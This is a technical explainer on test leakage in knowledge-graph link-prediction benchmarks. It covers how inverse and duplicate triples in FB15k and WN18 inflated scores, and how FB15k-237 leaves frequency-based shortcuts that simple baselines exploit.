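# Test leakage in knowledge-graph benchmarks: why held-out facts can often be inferred from the training data

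## Knowledge graphs, random splits and what counts as leakage

A knowledge graph stores facts as typed links between entities. Each fact is a triple, written (head entity, relation, tail entity). For example, (Marie Curie, birthPlace, Warsaw) links a person to a city by the relation birthPlace. Wikidata holds more than 100 million items in this form. Freebase, YAGO and DBpedia are also general-purpose graphs, while WordNet records how English word senses relate to one another, and biomedical graphs link drugs, genes and diseases. All of these graphs are incomplete. For more than a decade, researchers have trained models to predict the missing facts and tested them on triples removed from the graph before training.

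Test leakage is information in the training data that reveals a test answer and would not be there when someone needs the prediction in practice. It inflated scores on FB15k and WN18, the two datasets on which researchers compared most early models, and led to the revised versions FB15k-237 and WN18RR. *KG20C & KG20C-QA* (2025) describes the revised versions as widely used standard test beds, and *KGATE* (Loire, Brière and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a software library for training such models, still benchmarks on both. Of the five other libraries in its feature table, three have no check for leakage and two check only for exact duplicates.

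### Why graphs have gaps

*Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (Rossi, Firmani and colleagues, 2020) cites figures showing that over 70% of the people in Freebase have no recorded place of birth and over 99% have no recorded ethnicity. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) traces such gaps to several causes. The websites and books used to build a graph are themselves incomplete, and programs cannot reach some of them. Programs that extract facts from text also miss many of them; the best found about 75% on one popular test. Human editors have limited time. A small example graph in the paper records Marie Curie's Nobel Prize in Physics but not the one in Chemistry, and her Polish citizenship but not her Russian or French citizenship.

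A missing triple is therefore weak evidence that a fact is false. Under the closed-world assumption, a graph with no triple for Curie's Australian citizenship implies that she was not Australian. Under the open-world assumption, which is the appropriate one for most large graphs built from the web, the answer is "unknown". Such a graph supplies plenty of true statements and practically no false ones, but testing triple classification, the task of deciding whether a given triple is true or false, requires both. Plausible triples that have been checked and found false are called hard negatives. The CoDEx dataset includes some, but finding and checking them takes labour, so most of the field has settled for ranking instead.

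### How a query is ranked and scored

Link prediction is the task of filling in the missing head or tail of a triple. Each test triple gives two queries, (head, relation, ?) and (?, relation, tail). For each query, the model scores every entity in the dataset as a candidate for the missing position, and the result is the rank of the removed entity.

Akrami, Saeef and colleagues (2020) explain the procedure in *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* using the films of Tim Burton, and the example here extends theirs. Suppose the test triple is (Tim Burton, film, Edward Scissorhands) and a model ranks answers to the query (Tim Burton, film, ?) in the order below. The order and the gap in the graph are invented.

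| Place by score | Candidate | Status | Effect on the filtered rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice in Wonderland | true, in the training set | the tester removes it |
| 2 | Big Fish | true, but absent from the dataset | counts as a mistake |
| 3 | Edward Scissorhands | the test answer | rank 2 |
| 4 | A Room with a View | false | none |

The raw rank of the answer is 3. But the dataset also correctly records *Alice in Wonderland* as a Burton film, so a model that ranks it first has made no error. In *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data* (2013), Bordes, Usunier and colleagues proposed first removing every other candidate that would complete a triple already in the training, validation or test set, and then computing the rank. This gives the filtered rank, here 2, which papers now normally report.

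Filtering removes only the true answers recorded in the dataset. *Big Fish* is also a Burton film, but without a triple recording this, the tester treats it as a wrong answer, and a model that ranks it above the test answer loses a place. Ali, Berrendorf and colleagues (2020) warn of these unknown true answers in *Bringing Light Into the Dark* and advise looking at a model's actual predictions as well as its score. Akrami and colleagues make a sharper criticism, that the metric penalises a model for finding true triples missing from the dataset, even though finding them is the purpose of the task.

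The two most common summary metrics in the literature are MRR and Hits@k. MRR (mean reciprocal rank) is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer. Hits@k is the share of test queries whose correct answer ranks in the top k. Suppose the Burton triple yields rank 2 for its tail query and rank 1 for its head query, and a second test triple yields ranks 4 and 20. Then MRR is (1/2 + 1 + 1/4 + 1/20) / 4 = 0.45, Hits@1 is 25% and Hits@10 is 75%. If the worst rank changes from 20 to 2,000, MRR falls only to about 0.44, but the plain average of the ranks rises from 6.75 to about 502. Researchers have moved away from the plain average because a few bad cases can change it this much. MRR depends mostly on how many correct answers rank first, and a model that can copy the answer will rank it first.

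Scores can depend heavily on how ties are broken and which software is used. When several entities get the same score, the tester has to decide how to order them, and Rossi and colleagues point out that under the most lenient convention, a model that scores all entities equally would look perfect. Loire and colleagues trained the same model on FB15k-237 in seven libraries with the same nominal settings and obtained MRRs from 0.06 to 0.24. Two published scores can be safely compared only when the same code produced both.

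### Embedding models and rule-based models

An embedding model learns a vector (a list of numbers) for each entity and relation and scores triples from those vectors. The best-known early example is TransE, which Bordes and colleagues introduced in the same 2013 paper. It uses the formula h + r ≈ t, which means that the head's vector plus the relation's vector should be close to the tail's vector. The closer the sum is, the higher the triple's score. Training starts from random vectors. For each training triple, the program makes a corrupted one by swapping in a random head or tail, then adjusts the vectors until the true triple fits better than the corrupted one by a set margin. Twenty numbers per entity were enough for the WordNet data and fifty for FB15k. Later models use the same scheme with different scoring formulas.

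The formula shows how such a model can exploit a fact that the graph stores in both directions. If r and r′ are inverse relations, the triples (h, r, t) and (t, r′, h) state the same fact. If h + r ≈ t and t + r′ ≈ h, then r′ ≈ −r. Once training has made the two relation vectors roughly opposite, a training triple (h, r, t) is enough to rank h near the top for the query (t, r′, ?), even though the model never saw (t, r′, h).

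A rule-based model predicts a triple when an if-then pattern matches the training graph. AMIE, a program that searches a graph for such patterns, might find that if a is a citizen of c and a has a child b, then b is a citizen of c. Many rules are rough guesses. Akrami and colleagues quote, for example, a rule that a person was born in a place where they lived. To answer a query, they collected all the rules that end in the query's relation, ranked each proposed entity by the highest confidence among the rules that proposed it, and broke ties by the number of those rules. Rule-based models are useful for studying leakage because researchers can see which rule produced an answer. If the rule is "if x has part y, then y is part of x", the model has in effect copied the answer from the training graph.

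### Why a random split leaks

Researchers usually obtain their test triples by randomly splitting the graph's triples into training, validation and test sets, with the validation set used for tuning. Bordes and colleagues did this with the 592,213 triples of FB15k. Random splitting is accepted practice in most of machine learning because it favours no model. It assumes that moving an example to the test set also removes its information from the training set, and triples often violate that assumption. WordNet's data, for example, contain both (europe, has_part, republic_of_estonia) and (republic_of_estonia, part_of, europe). These triples state the same fact, but a random split assigns each one separately, so one can end up in the training set and the other in the test set.

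The size of the problem follows from simple probability. Suppose the graph stores a fact as two triples, and a random split sends a share p of all triples to training. If one of the two is in the test set, the other is in the training set with probability p, regardless of the fact or the model. If a share s of all triples in the dataset have such a partner, then a share s × p of test triples should, on average, have theirs in the training set.

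WN18 can be used to check this. It has 151,442 triples, of which 141,442 are in training, so p is 93.4%. Akrami and colleagues found that 4,658 of the 5,000 test triples, or 93.2%, have their reverse in the training set. The closeness of the two rates implies that s is close to 1. This is consistent with WN18's relations, since 14 of the 18 form seven inverse pairs and three more are symmetric, which means they hold in both directions and the same fact can appear twice under one relation name. If this reasoning is right, training triples should also have their partners in training at about the same rate as test triples, and 92.5% of them do.

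FB15k is a less extreme case, with p at 81.6%. Akrami and colleagues found the reverse in training for 70.3% of test triples and 70.0% of training triples. Dividing these shares by p gives an s of about 86%. At that value, about 5,080 test triples should have their reverse in the test set itself. The actual count is 4,992, so chance alone nearly accounts for these figures.

Reshuffling would therefore not help, because every new random split leaks at the same expected rate. A smaller training set would not reduce leakage enough, since an even split would still expose half of the doubled facts. A larger training set increases leakage. If a fact has two other copies and p is 90%, the chance that at least one of them ends up in training is 99%.

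The effect on scores is clearest in comparisons that change only how copies are handled. In *Benchmarking the impact of data leakage on the performance of knowledge graph…*, Brière, Stosskopf and colleagues (2026) worked with ShepherdKG, a graph of over five million triples for diagnosing rare diseases. Three of its relations have no direction (if one protein interacts with another, the reverse is also true), but most embedding models expect one. The usual workaround is to add each such triple again in reverse under a new relation name, so preparing the data creates the second copy. The researchers split the graph in two ways, once at random and once with the counterparts of all validation and test triples removed from training.

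Removing those copies lowered the MRR of ComplEx, an embedding model that uses complex numbers, from 0.46 to 0.30 over all relations. On links between diseases, models such as ComplEx dropped from as high as 0.6 to below 0.1, which means that almost all of their score there came from copying. But RESCAL, another embedding model, lost little (0.41 to 0.38), and TransE went from an already low 0.23 to 0.22. Three models that compute an entity's vector from those of its neighbours changed by at most 0.006. Because models benefit from a leak to different degrees, it can change their ranking as well as their scores. ComplEx scored higher than RESCAL only when the copies were included.

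### Inference is the purpose of the task

A benchmark is not necessarily flawed because its test answers can be inferred from the training data. A model that completes a graph from its own contents has only other triples to go on. If nothing in the training set were relevant to a test triple, a model could find the answer only by luck, and the test would measure nothing. *What is Learned in Knowledge Graph Embeddings?* (Douglas, Simkin and colleagues, 2021) lists regularities in Wikidata that a good model should exploit. A person's native language is also a language that the person speaks. If one region borders another, the second also borders the first. Somebody who works in a place probably speaks its official language. Even a very simple inference like these may be useful if nobody has drawn it yet.

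Akrami and colleagues define leakage differently, as training on features that would not be available when someone applies the model to a real prediction. By this definition, a test triple is affected if the triple that supports its answer would not be in the graph when a user needs the answer. This is the case for WordNet's inverse pairs, because anyone who enters flower as a hypernym (a broader term) of sunflower also gets the hyponym entry, which is the same fact read from the narrower term. The graph therefore contains either both triples, in which case there is nothing to predict, or neither, in which case there is nothing to copy. The random split creates the test cases in which exactly one is missing.

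Inferring spoken languages from native languages may be different. If editors often fill in a person's native language and leave the list of spoken languages empty, the first triple is available when the second is missing, and a model that infers the second is useful. The two cases have almost the same logical form, a one-step rule from one relation to another, but differ in how facts are added to the graph. Akrami and colleagues accept that some reverse triples are worth predicting, because the two relations merely correlate or because the sources did not supply both facts together. Predicting the border relation could be useful or not, depending on whether the graph's software adds the reverse triple automatically.

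The criterion is therefore sound in principle but hard to apply, because a file of triples doesn't record how they were added. Freebase labelled its reverse relations, so Akrami and colleagues could use the labels. For other relations they had to rely on overlap, treating two relations in FB15k as near-duplicates when more than 80% of the entity pairs of each also occurred with the other. Overlap is only a proxy for how the triples were added. Place of birth and place of death link many of the same people to the same towns, yet they are separate facts that a biographer may learn decades apart. Deleting every overlapping pair therefore discards legitimate evidence, and a mechanical filter can also miss real leakage.

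Other definitions require the same judgement. Loire and colleagues describe leakage as the presence in training of information that should belong to the test set alone, which leaves the reader to decide what should belong there. Brière and colleagues use a broader definition that also considers the data on which the model will eventually run, so a test set unlike real use counts as leakage even if it contains no copies of training data. Leakage also affects research outside knowledge graphs. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected reports of leakage and related errors from 17 scientific fields, affecting 329 papers. They also re-examined studies claiming that complex models predict civil wars better than decades-old statistical methods, and found that this advantage disappeared once they corrected the leaks.

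### Copies, frequencies and chains

A high score on a link prediction benchmark can come from stored copies, answer frequencies or multi-step inference, and the criterion classifies each differently.

Stored copies are single training triples that already contain the test fact, so one lookup is enough to find it. They arise from inverse relations, symmetric relations and duplicate relations (those that link mostly the same pairs of entities in the same direction). Stored copies fail the criterion more often than other cases do, because the copy and the original usually enter the graph together.

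A frequency baseline ranks answers only by how often they occur with the relation in training, without using the head entity. If the missing fact is the language a person speaks, it ranks the most common languages first for everyone. Douglas and colleagues tried such a baseline on a benchmark drawn from Wikidata with 2.5 million entities and got an MRR of 0.23 for missing tails. Part of that score came from a shortcut in the evaluation, which compared the right answer with only 500 randomly drawn entities instead of all of them. Wikidata has about 250 languages, so such a sample has only about a 5% chance of containing one, and the correct language usually ranks first because it is the only language on the list.

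Cartesian product relations, which link every (or nearly every) head to every tail, produce an effect similar to the frequency effect. For example, FB15k has a relation between places and the months for which it holds climate data. Every city is linked to every month, so a model that has learned the set of twelve months can predict every fact in the relation. Akrami and colleagues doubt that anyone needs to predict such facts, such as whether Tokyo has a climate in January.

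A random split inflates the scores of methods that rely on answer frequencies, because it draws test triples from the same pool as training triples. Answers that are common in training are therefore also common in the test, whereas the gaps people want to fill may concern obscure entities. Using these frequencies is not leakage in the strict sense, since a user would have them too.

Multi-step inference combines several triples, none of which states the answer. To guess that a person speaks Portuguese, a model might go from the person to their workplace, from the workplace to the country it is in, and from the country to its official language. Each link is a separate fact that somebody had reason to record for its own sake, so this kind of evidence normally passes the criterion. Advocates of embedding models are referring to this kind of inference when they say the models learn rules. TransE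 can represent such a chain by adding vectors. If the vectors of two relations sum to the vector of a third, following the first two relations leads to the same place as following the third.

The scores may not come from such rules. Douglas and colleagues trained TransE on the Wikidata benchmark but left the relation vectors untrained, which should severely limit its ability to learn rules, yet the MRR hardly changed. When they replaced all relation names with a single one, the MRR fell only from 0.43 to 0.36. They then made the ranking harder by drawing half of the competing candidates according to how often each occurs with the relation. TransE then scored 0.13, compared with 0.09 with untrained relation vectors and 0.06 with a single relation name.

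## FB15k and WN18: test triples stored backwards in the training set

Bordes and colleagues introduced FB15k and WN18 in 2013, in the paper that presented TransE. For FB15k, they chose entities and relations with at least 100 mentions in Freebase, and kept only entities that also appear in Wikilinks, a database of links to Wikipedia pages. This left 14,951 entities and 1,345 relations. WN18, which uses data from their earlier work, has 18 relations and 40,943 entities, each a WordNet word sense.

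Reconstructing either dataset is difficult. When Akrami and colleagues asked FB15k's creators which Freebase snapshot they had used, the creators could not remember the date. The closest match among the surviving snapshots, from May 5, 2013, contained 99.54% of FB15k's triples. Li (2026) reports in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* that the source snapshot is no longer available. Li also applied WN18's stated selection rule to WordNet and compared the result with WN18's actual entity set. The overlap (shared entities divided by all entities in either set) was 0.149, and the best simple rule Li could find reached 0.595.

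### Why the inverses come in pairs

Freebase stores facts in both directions to make the graph convenient to search from either end, according to *Comprehensive Analysis of Freebase and Dataset Creation for Robust Evaluation* (Shirvani-Mahdavi, Akrami and colleagues, 2023). A new fact entered Freebase as two triples. For example, film/directed_by leads from *A Room with a View* to James Ivory, and director/film leads from Ivory back to the film. A special relation, reverse_property, records which relations are inverses of each other.

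Bordes and colleagues removed relations marked as reversed, such as "!/people/person/nationality", where the exclamation mark means that head and tail have swapped places. But inverses with their own names, such as director/film, stayed in the dataset.

Akrami and colleagues counted 396,148 shortcuts among FB15k's 592,213 triples, or about two thirds. A shortcut joins two Freebase edges into one. For example, Freebase connects the award, nominee and film in an award nomination to an unnamed mediator node. FB15k leaves out that node and links the BAFTA Award for Best Film directly to *A Room with a View*. Each of the two original edges has an inverse, so shortcuts come in inverse pairs too.

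WordNet's pairs come from its vocabulary, which has a name for each direction of most relations. All but one of WN18's relations are symmetric or have an inverse.

Researchers already knew about the problem in similar data. *Traversing Knowledge Graphs in Vector Space* (2015) uses other subsets of WordNet and Freebase, which Socher and colleagues published in 2013. It notes that a query is easy if the inverse triple is in the training set. It follows Socher and colleagues in excluding such "trivial" queries from the test set, a filter that FB15k and WN18 lacked.

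### A model that sees only direct links

Toutanova and Chen (2015), in *Observed versus latent features for knowledge base and text inference*, compared embedding models with a much simpler model that scores a triple from yes-or-no features of the training graph. The simpler model learns one weight per feature and no vectors.

Each node feature indicates a particular entity in a particular position of a relation. For example, one is on whenever the tail of a nationality triple is the United States, and it gets a high weight because that answer is common. A model with only these features is in effect a frequency baseline.

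Link features record whether the two entities already share a triple in training. For a candidate (h, r, t), a feature is on if the training set contains (h, r′, t) for some other relation r′, or if it contains (t, r′, h). Each combination of r, r′ and direction has its own weight, and the link score is the sum of the weights that are on:

f(h, r, t) = Σ w(r′, r) · [(h, r′, t) is in training] + Σ v(r′, r) · [(t, r′, h) is in training]

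Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. If r′ is the inverse of r, training makes v(r′, r) large, and the model ranks the entity from the stored triple first. The model cannot follow paths of two or more steps.

Toutanova and Chen compared it with DistMult, an embedding model that multiplies the head, relation and tail vectors element by element and sums the products. They report MRR multiplied by 100, so their 77.9 for link features on FB15k appears below as 0.779. The DistMult scores for WN18 come from an earlier paper they cite.

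| Model | FB15k MRR | FB15k Hits@10 | WN18 MRR | WN18 Hits@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node features | 0.216 | 32.4% | 0.029 | 5.0% |
| Link features | 0.779 | 80.4% | 0.938 | 93.9% |
| Node and link features | 0.822 | 87.0% | 0.940 | 94.3% |
| DistMult | 0.555 | 79.7% | 0.830 | 94.2% |

Answer frequencies are almost useless on WN18, where direct links account for nearly the whole score. Frequencies help more on FB15k, but links are still much better predictors. Restricting the candidates to entities of a suitable type raised DistMult's MRR on FB15k to 0.631, well below the MRR of the link features.

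DistMult nearly matches the link features on Hits@10, so it falls behind mainly in how it ranks answers within the top ten. The likely reason is that its formula uses multiplication, which gives the same result in any order, so (h, r, t) and (t, r, h) always get the same score. If a query asks for the broader term of "cat", DistMult scores kinds of cat as highly as the correct answer, "feline". When Akrami and colleagues ran DistMult on WN18, it ranked the correct answer in the top ten for about 94% of queries but first for only 75%. ComplEx, which can distinguish the two directions, scored about 94% on both measures.

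### The inverse model

Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues (2017), in *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, reduced the idea to a single rule with no trained weights, which they call the inverse model. It starts by finding the inverse relations. For each pair of relations r₁ and r₂, the program checks how often a triple (s, r₁, o) occurs together with (o, r₂, s). It treats the two relations as inverses if this share is at least

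0.99 − (f_v + f_t),

where f_v and f_t are the validation and test sets' shares of all triples. The subtraction allows for the partners that the random split puts outside the training set. The threshold works out at 92.4% for WN18 and 80.6% for FB15k, in each case one percentage point below the overlap expected of a perfect pair.

To rank the answers for the test triple (feline, hyponym, cat), the program then looks for (cat, hypernym, feline) outside the test set. If it finds k matching candidates, it assigns them the top k ranks in random order. If it finds none, it gives the correct answer a random rank.

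The rule's MRR on WN18 was 0.963, higher than that of any embedding model in the comparison. ConvE, a neural network introduced in the same paper, scored 0.943 and ComplEx 0.941. On FB15k the rule scored 0.660, about the same as ConvE (0.657) but below ComplEx (0.692) and the best model listed (0.725). The paper's abstract describes the rule as state of the art on both datasets, which is true of WN18, but in the current version of the paper at least one other model scores higher on each FB15k metric. A bug fix in 2018 slightly raised the rule's results on WN18 and lowered them on FB15k.

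The rule either finds a reversed copy of the test triple in the training set or guesses at random, so its Hits@1 (65.8%) and Hits@10 (66.0%) on FB15k are almost equal. The guesses also explain its poor mean rank of 2,501, compared with 51 for ConvE. The rule guesses on about 34% of test triples, and a random rank among 14,951 entities averages about 7,500, so the guesses alone would add about 2,550 to the mean rank.

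The WN18 result needs a correction in the embedding models' favour. The rule placed 96.4% of the answers in the top ten, although only 93.2% of test triples have their reverse in training, probably because "outside the test set" includes the validation set. Training and validation together hold 96.7% of WN18, and nearly every triple has a reverse, so a lookup in both should succeed about 96.5% of the time. The embedding models learned from the training set alone. With the same restriction, the one-line rule would probably reach about 93%, which would match the best models on WN18 but not beat them (ConvE's Hits@1 is 93.5%).

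On FB15k the rule misses some reversed copies. It finds a reverse in training or validation for 66% of test triples, but by the same calculation about 77% should have one. The strict threshold is probably part of the reason, because an average FB15k relation has only about 360 training triples. With so few, the overlap of a genuine inverse pair can easily fall a point or more below its expected value by chance.

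### The overlap rule

Akrami and colleagues used a fixed threshold and looked for duplicate relations as well as inverses. Let T₁ and T₂ be the sets of (head, tail) pairs that r₁ and r₂ link, and let |r₁| and |r₂| be the numbers of triples in the two relations. The relations are duplicates if

|T₁ ∩ T₂| / |r₁| > 0.8 and |T₁ ∩ T₂| / |r₂| > 0.8.

The test for reverse duplicates is the same, except that the head and tail of every pair in T₂ are swapped. Both ratios must pass, so a small relation whose pairs all appear in a much larger one does not count as its duplicate.

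Two of the duplicate relations in FB15k concern American football. The first links a position to the players who have held it over their careers. The second, a shortcut through a mediator node, links a position to the players who fill it for a particular team. Most players keep the same position throughout their careers, so the two relations largely overlap, with ratios of 0.87 and 0.97.

A simple model that copies answers between relations with more than 80% overlap had a Hits@1 of 71.6% on FB15k and 96.4% on WN18. The best embedding models in the same study had 73.8% and 94.6%. The simple model's score on WN18 again exceeds the share of test triples whose reverse is in the training set, so this model may also have used the validation triples.

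Some software now includes overlap tests of this sort. The library by Loire and colleagues detects near-duplicate, near-reverse-duplicate and Cartesian product relations, splits the graph, and then deletes the leaked triples from the training set. Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues see no benefit in including reverse triples, but advise anyone who includes them to keep both triples in a pair on the same side of the split.

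### What the 81% and 94% count

Toutanova and Chen report that 80.9% of test triples in FB15k and 94.0% in WN18 have two entities that are directly linked in the training set, under any relation and in either direction. If the test triple says that someone works in a city, a training triple saying that the person lives there is enough. Dettmers and colleagues cite these figures as the share of leakage through inverse relations, but inverse relations are only some of these links. The broader definition also explains the link-feature model's results, since its Hits@10 scores, 80.4% on FB15k and 93.9% on WN18, nearly equal the shares of test triples with such a link.

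As the previous section noted, 70.3% of FB15k's test triples and 93.2% of WN18's have strict reverses in the training set. Akrami and colleagues obtained the FB15k figure from Freebase's own reverse_property labels, which gave 41,529 of 59,071 test triples. *LineaRE* (2020), a paper on another embedding model, reports a nearly identical 70.22% and puts symmetric triples in a separate category. Ravishankar, Chandrahas and Talukdar (2017) reported a much lower pair of figures in *Revisiting Simple Neural Networks for Learning Representations of Knowledge Graphs*. They called a test triple trivial if its reverse was in the training set under an inverse relation, and they counted two relations as inverses if at least 80% of one relation's training triples appeared reversed under the other.

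| Source | What counts | FB15k | WN18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toutanova and Chen | any direct link in training, either direction | 80.9% | 94.0% |
| Akrami and colleagues | the reverse triple in training | 70.3% | 93.2% |
| *LineaRE* | a reversed triple in training, symmetric cases apart | 70.22% | not given |
| Ravishankar and colleagues | the reverse in training, with inverses detected by an 80% rule | 54.42% | 72.12% |

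The definitions explain most of the differences. On WN18, the gap between 93.2% and 72.12% is 1,052 triples, exactly the number of symmetric-relation test triples whose reverses Akrami and colleagues found in the training set. Ravishankar and colleagues evidently did not compare relations with themselves. On FB15k, a perfect inverse pair should overlap by 81.6% in the training set, barely above their 80% threshold, so chance would push many real pairs below it.

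The gap between 70.3% and 80.9% on FB15k consists of about 6,300 test triples whose entities have a direct link that is not a labelled inverse. Some of these links are duplicates, but others may be separate facts that a good model should use, so quoting 81% as the amount of inverse leakage overstates it.

### How the rankings changed

Akrami and colleagues tested nine embedding models and the rule miner AMIE on FB15k and WN18 and on their reduced versions, FB15k-237 and WN18RR. They used the hyperparameters that came with each model's code. They also sorted FB15k's test triples by whether each had a reverse or duplicate in the training or test set, and compared results relation by relation. The table gives the MRR of seven of the ten methods, with each method's rank among the seven in brackets.

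| Method | FB15k | FB15k-237 |
|---|---|---|
| AMIE | 0.797 (1) | 0.308 (3) |
| RotatE | 0.791 (2) | 0.337 (2) |
| TuckER | 0.790 (3) | 0.355 (1) |
| ConvE | 0.698 (4) | 0.305 (4) |
| ComplEx | 0.685 (5) | 0.249 (6) |
| DistMult | 0.651 (6) | 0.238 (7) |
| TransE | 0.391 (7) | 0.288 (5) |

ComplEx and DistMult fell behind TransE. They had appeared to be large improvements on it, and had beaten it on FB15k in both software packages that Akrami and colleagues tried. RotatE, which represents a relation as a rotation, and TuckER, which factorises the whole table of possible triples, still beat TransE, but by much less.

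FB15k-237 is also smaller than FB15k. It keeps one relation from each redundant pair and drops rare relations, which reduces the training set from 483,142 triples to 272,115. The smaller training set may explain some of the fall in scores. Comparing test triples within FB15k avoids this problem. A single trained ConvE model had an MRR of 0.734 on test triples with redundant partners and 0.454 on those without, though the triples without partners may also be harder for other reasons.

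Akrami and colleagues took the test triples on which each newer model beat TransE and counted how many had a reverse or duplicate in the training set. On FB15k, judged by MRR, the share was 86% for DistMult, 85% for ComplEx, 79% for TuckER and 78% for both RotatE and ConvE. On WN18, it ranged from 94% to 99%. They conclude that the newer models improved mostly on these redundant triples.

These shares are less striking when compared with the test set as a whole. The paper's counts imply that between 70% and 78% of all FB15k test triples have a copy in training, so a model that improved equally on every kind of triple would also have most of its improvements on triples with copies. The 78% share for RotatE and ConvE is little or no higher than that. The shares for DistMult and ComplEx are clearly higher, and these are the two models that fell behind TransE on FB15k-237. When measured by Hits@1,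 the shares on FB15k rise to between 91% and 95%, so for all five models, the gains in ranking the correct answer first were concentrated on triples with copies.

Ravishankar and colleagues found a similar reversal with ER-MLP, a small neural network with a single hidden layer. Its MRR was lower than ComplEx's on FB15k (0.57 against 0.75) but higher on FB15k-237 (0.342 against 0.326). Toutanova and Chen's link-feature model fell from 0.779 on FB15k to 0.063 on FB15k-237, while their DistMult fell from 0.555 to 0.253. This reversal followed from how they chose the test triples, since they had removed every one whose entities were directly linked in training.

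Removing reverse triples does not always change how models rank. On WN18RR, TransE remained behind DistMult and ComplEx, possibly because that dataset still contains symmetric relations. Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues tested five models on all of Freebase, which has more than 80 million nodes, with and without reverse triples. Removing the reverses lowered TransE's MRR from 0.88 to 0.57 and RotatE's from 0.94 to 0.73. Nearly all of the loss was on relations that had an inverse. TransE's MRR on these fell from 0.89 to 0.56, but on relations without an inverse it fell only from 0.75 to 0.72. All five models kept their relative positions, and the gap between the best and the worst grew from 0.06 to 0.16.

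## FB15k-237: guessing from frequency after the inverse triples were removed

Toutanova and Chen made FB15k-237 from FB15k in 2015, in the same paper that exposed FB15k's direct links. They wanted a test set that required inference, without facts that follow trivially from an inverse or symmetric relation. Their filters stopped one-step copying, but for many of the remaining relations the answer is nearly always the same or always comes from the same short list. A method can score well on these relations just by counting how often each answer appears in the training data.

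### How FB15k-237 was made

Toutanova and Chen kept only the 401 most frequent relations of FB15k and compared the entity pairs of these relations. Two relations counted as duplicates if they shared at least 97% of their pairs, and as inverses if they did so after swapping head and tail. Keeping one relation from each redundant set left 237 relations. Finally, they deleted every validation and test triple whose two entities were already directly linked in the training set, under any relation and in either direction.

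| | FB15k | FB15k-237 | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | 14,951 | 14,541 | 97% |
| Relations | 1,345 | 237 | 18% |
| Training triples | 483,142 | 272,115 | 56% |
| Validation triples | 50,000 | 17,535 | 35% |
| Test triples | 59,071 | 20,466 | 35% |

Dropping relations affects the training and test sets alike, so it should have left about 56% of the test triples, or roughly 33,300. The final deletion reduced these to 20,466, so about 38% of them must still have had a direct link between their entities in training.

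The 97% test also missed some inverses. Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues point out that FB15k-237 contains both the relation from a university to its campuses and the one from a campus to its university, which Freebase labels as reverses. These misses do not leak answers into the test set, because the final deletion removes any test triple whose entities are linked in training, including those linked by its reverse.

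### Why copying fails

According to Akrami and colleagues, the Hits@1 of the rule that copies answers between overlapping relations falls from 71.6% on FB15k to 1.1% on FB15k-237. The MRR of the inverse model from Dettmers and colleagues falls from 0.660 to 0.010.

Using direct links now makes predictions less accurate. Toutanova and Chen's node features, which record only how well an entity suits a position in a relation, have an MRR of 0.235 on FB15k-237. Adding the link features lowers it to 0.226. The likely reason is that linked pairs in the training set often have a second link, so the model learns to favour candidates that already share a triple with the query entity, and these are always wrong in the test set.

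The deletion therefore left a new clue. Anyone who knows how the test set was made can rule out every entity linked to the query entity in the training set, because none of them can be the answer. Someone filling a real gap in a knowledge graph cannot safely do this. Ordinary training cannot teach a model to rule out these entities, since the training triples do not follow the pattern, but tuning on the validation set could slightly favour doing so.

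### The frequency baseline

Safavi and Koutra (2020), in *CoDEx*, measured how far counting alone can go. Their frequency baseline has no trained parameters. For a query (h, r, ?), it works as follows:

1. Count how often each entity t occurs as the tail of r in the training set, and divide by the number of training triples with r. This gives the score n(r, t) / n(r).
2. Remove each tail t for which the training set already contains (h, r, t).
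3. If no tails are left, go back to the scores from step 1.
4. Rank the entities by score, and give entities with equal scores the average of the ranks they occupy.

Head queries work the same way with the positions reversed. The baseline uses the known entity only to exclude answers already recorded for it in the graph.

Safavi and Koutra compared the baseline with the best pretrained embedding model they had for each of two datasets, FB15k-237 and CoDEx-M, a Wikidata extract of similar size.

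| Dataset | Frequency baseline (MRR) | Best embedding model (MRR) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | 0.236 | 0.356 (RESCAL) | 0.120 |
| CoDEx-M | 0.135 | 0.337 (ComplEx) | 0.202 |

Embedding models score about the same on FB15k-237 and CoDEx-M, but the baseline reaches two thirds of the embedding model's score on FB15k-237 and only 40% on CoDEx-M. The median improvement over the baseline per relation was 8 percentage points on FB15k-237 and 20 on CoDEx-M. For nearly 40% of FB15k-237's test set, RESCAL improved on the baseline by less than five points, and for 15% it did no better or did worse.

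Toutanova and Chen's results already contained a similar comparison. Their node features scored 0.235, almost the same as the later baseline, although their method learned its weights and limited the candidates to entities of a suitable type. An embedding model they tested, E, also scored 0.235. It learns how well an entity suits each end of a relation but cannot relate the head to the tail. The best embedding model in the 2015 comparison, a combination of E and DistMult, scored 0.266.

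Embedding models outscored frequency counting by 0.031 in 2015 and by 0.120 in 2020. This margin roughly quadrupled, while the headline score rose by a third, from 0.266 to 0.356. The margin is the better measure of how much the models learned about particular entities.

The baseline also helps in interpreting weak results. *On Large-Scale Evaluation of Embedding Models for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Shirvani-Mahdavi, Akrami and Li, 2025) reprints FB15k-237 scores from a 2023 paper by the same group for TransE, DistMult, ComplEx and RotatE, all trained with the same software. The four MRRs lie between 0.23 and 0.24, and the paper describes the differences as mostly marginal. It gives no frequency baseline, which would have shown that all four models did about as well as counting. Loire and colleagues ran one model in seven libraries and got scores of 0.06 to 0.24, which are no better than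 counting. Different evaluation code makes these comparisons inexact, but running a baseline in the same code would show whether the models beat it and would take very little computation.

### Skewed relations

Safavi and Koutra trace the baseline's success to two kinds of relation. One is the skewed relation, in which a single entity fills the head or tail position at least half of the time. Skewed relations account for 15.98% of test triples in FB15k-237 and 1.26% in CoDEx-M.

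In the extreme case, a relation has only one possible answer. Eleven relations in FB15k-237 have a single tail, including one that assigns a category to a topic's web page. They make up 3.22% of tail queries. Half of all queries are tail queries, so a method that always gives the one known tail gains about 0.016 in overall MRR from these relations.

Gender is a less extreme example, with "male" as the tail in 78.41% of its triples. If the remaining tails are all "female" and the test set has the same proportions, ranking "male" first and "female" second for everyone gives an MRR of 0.784 + 0.216/2, or about 0.89, on tail queries.

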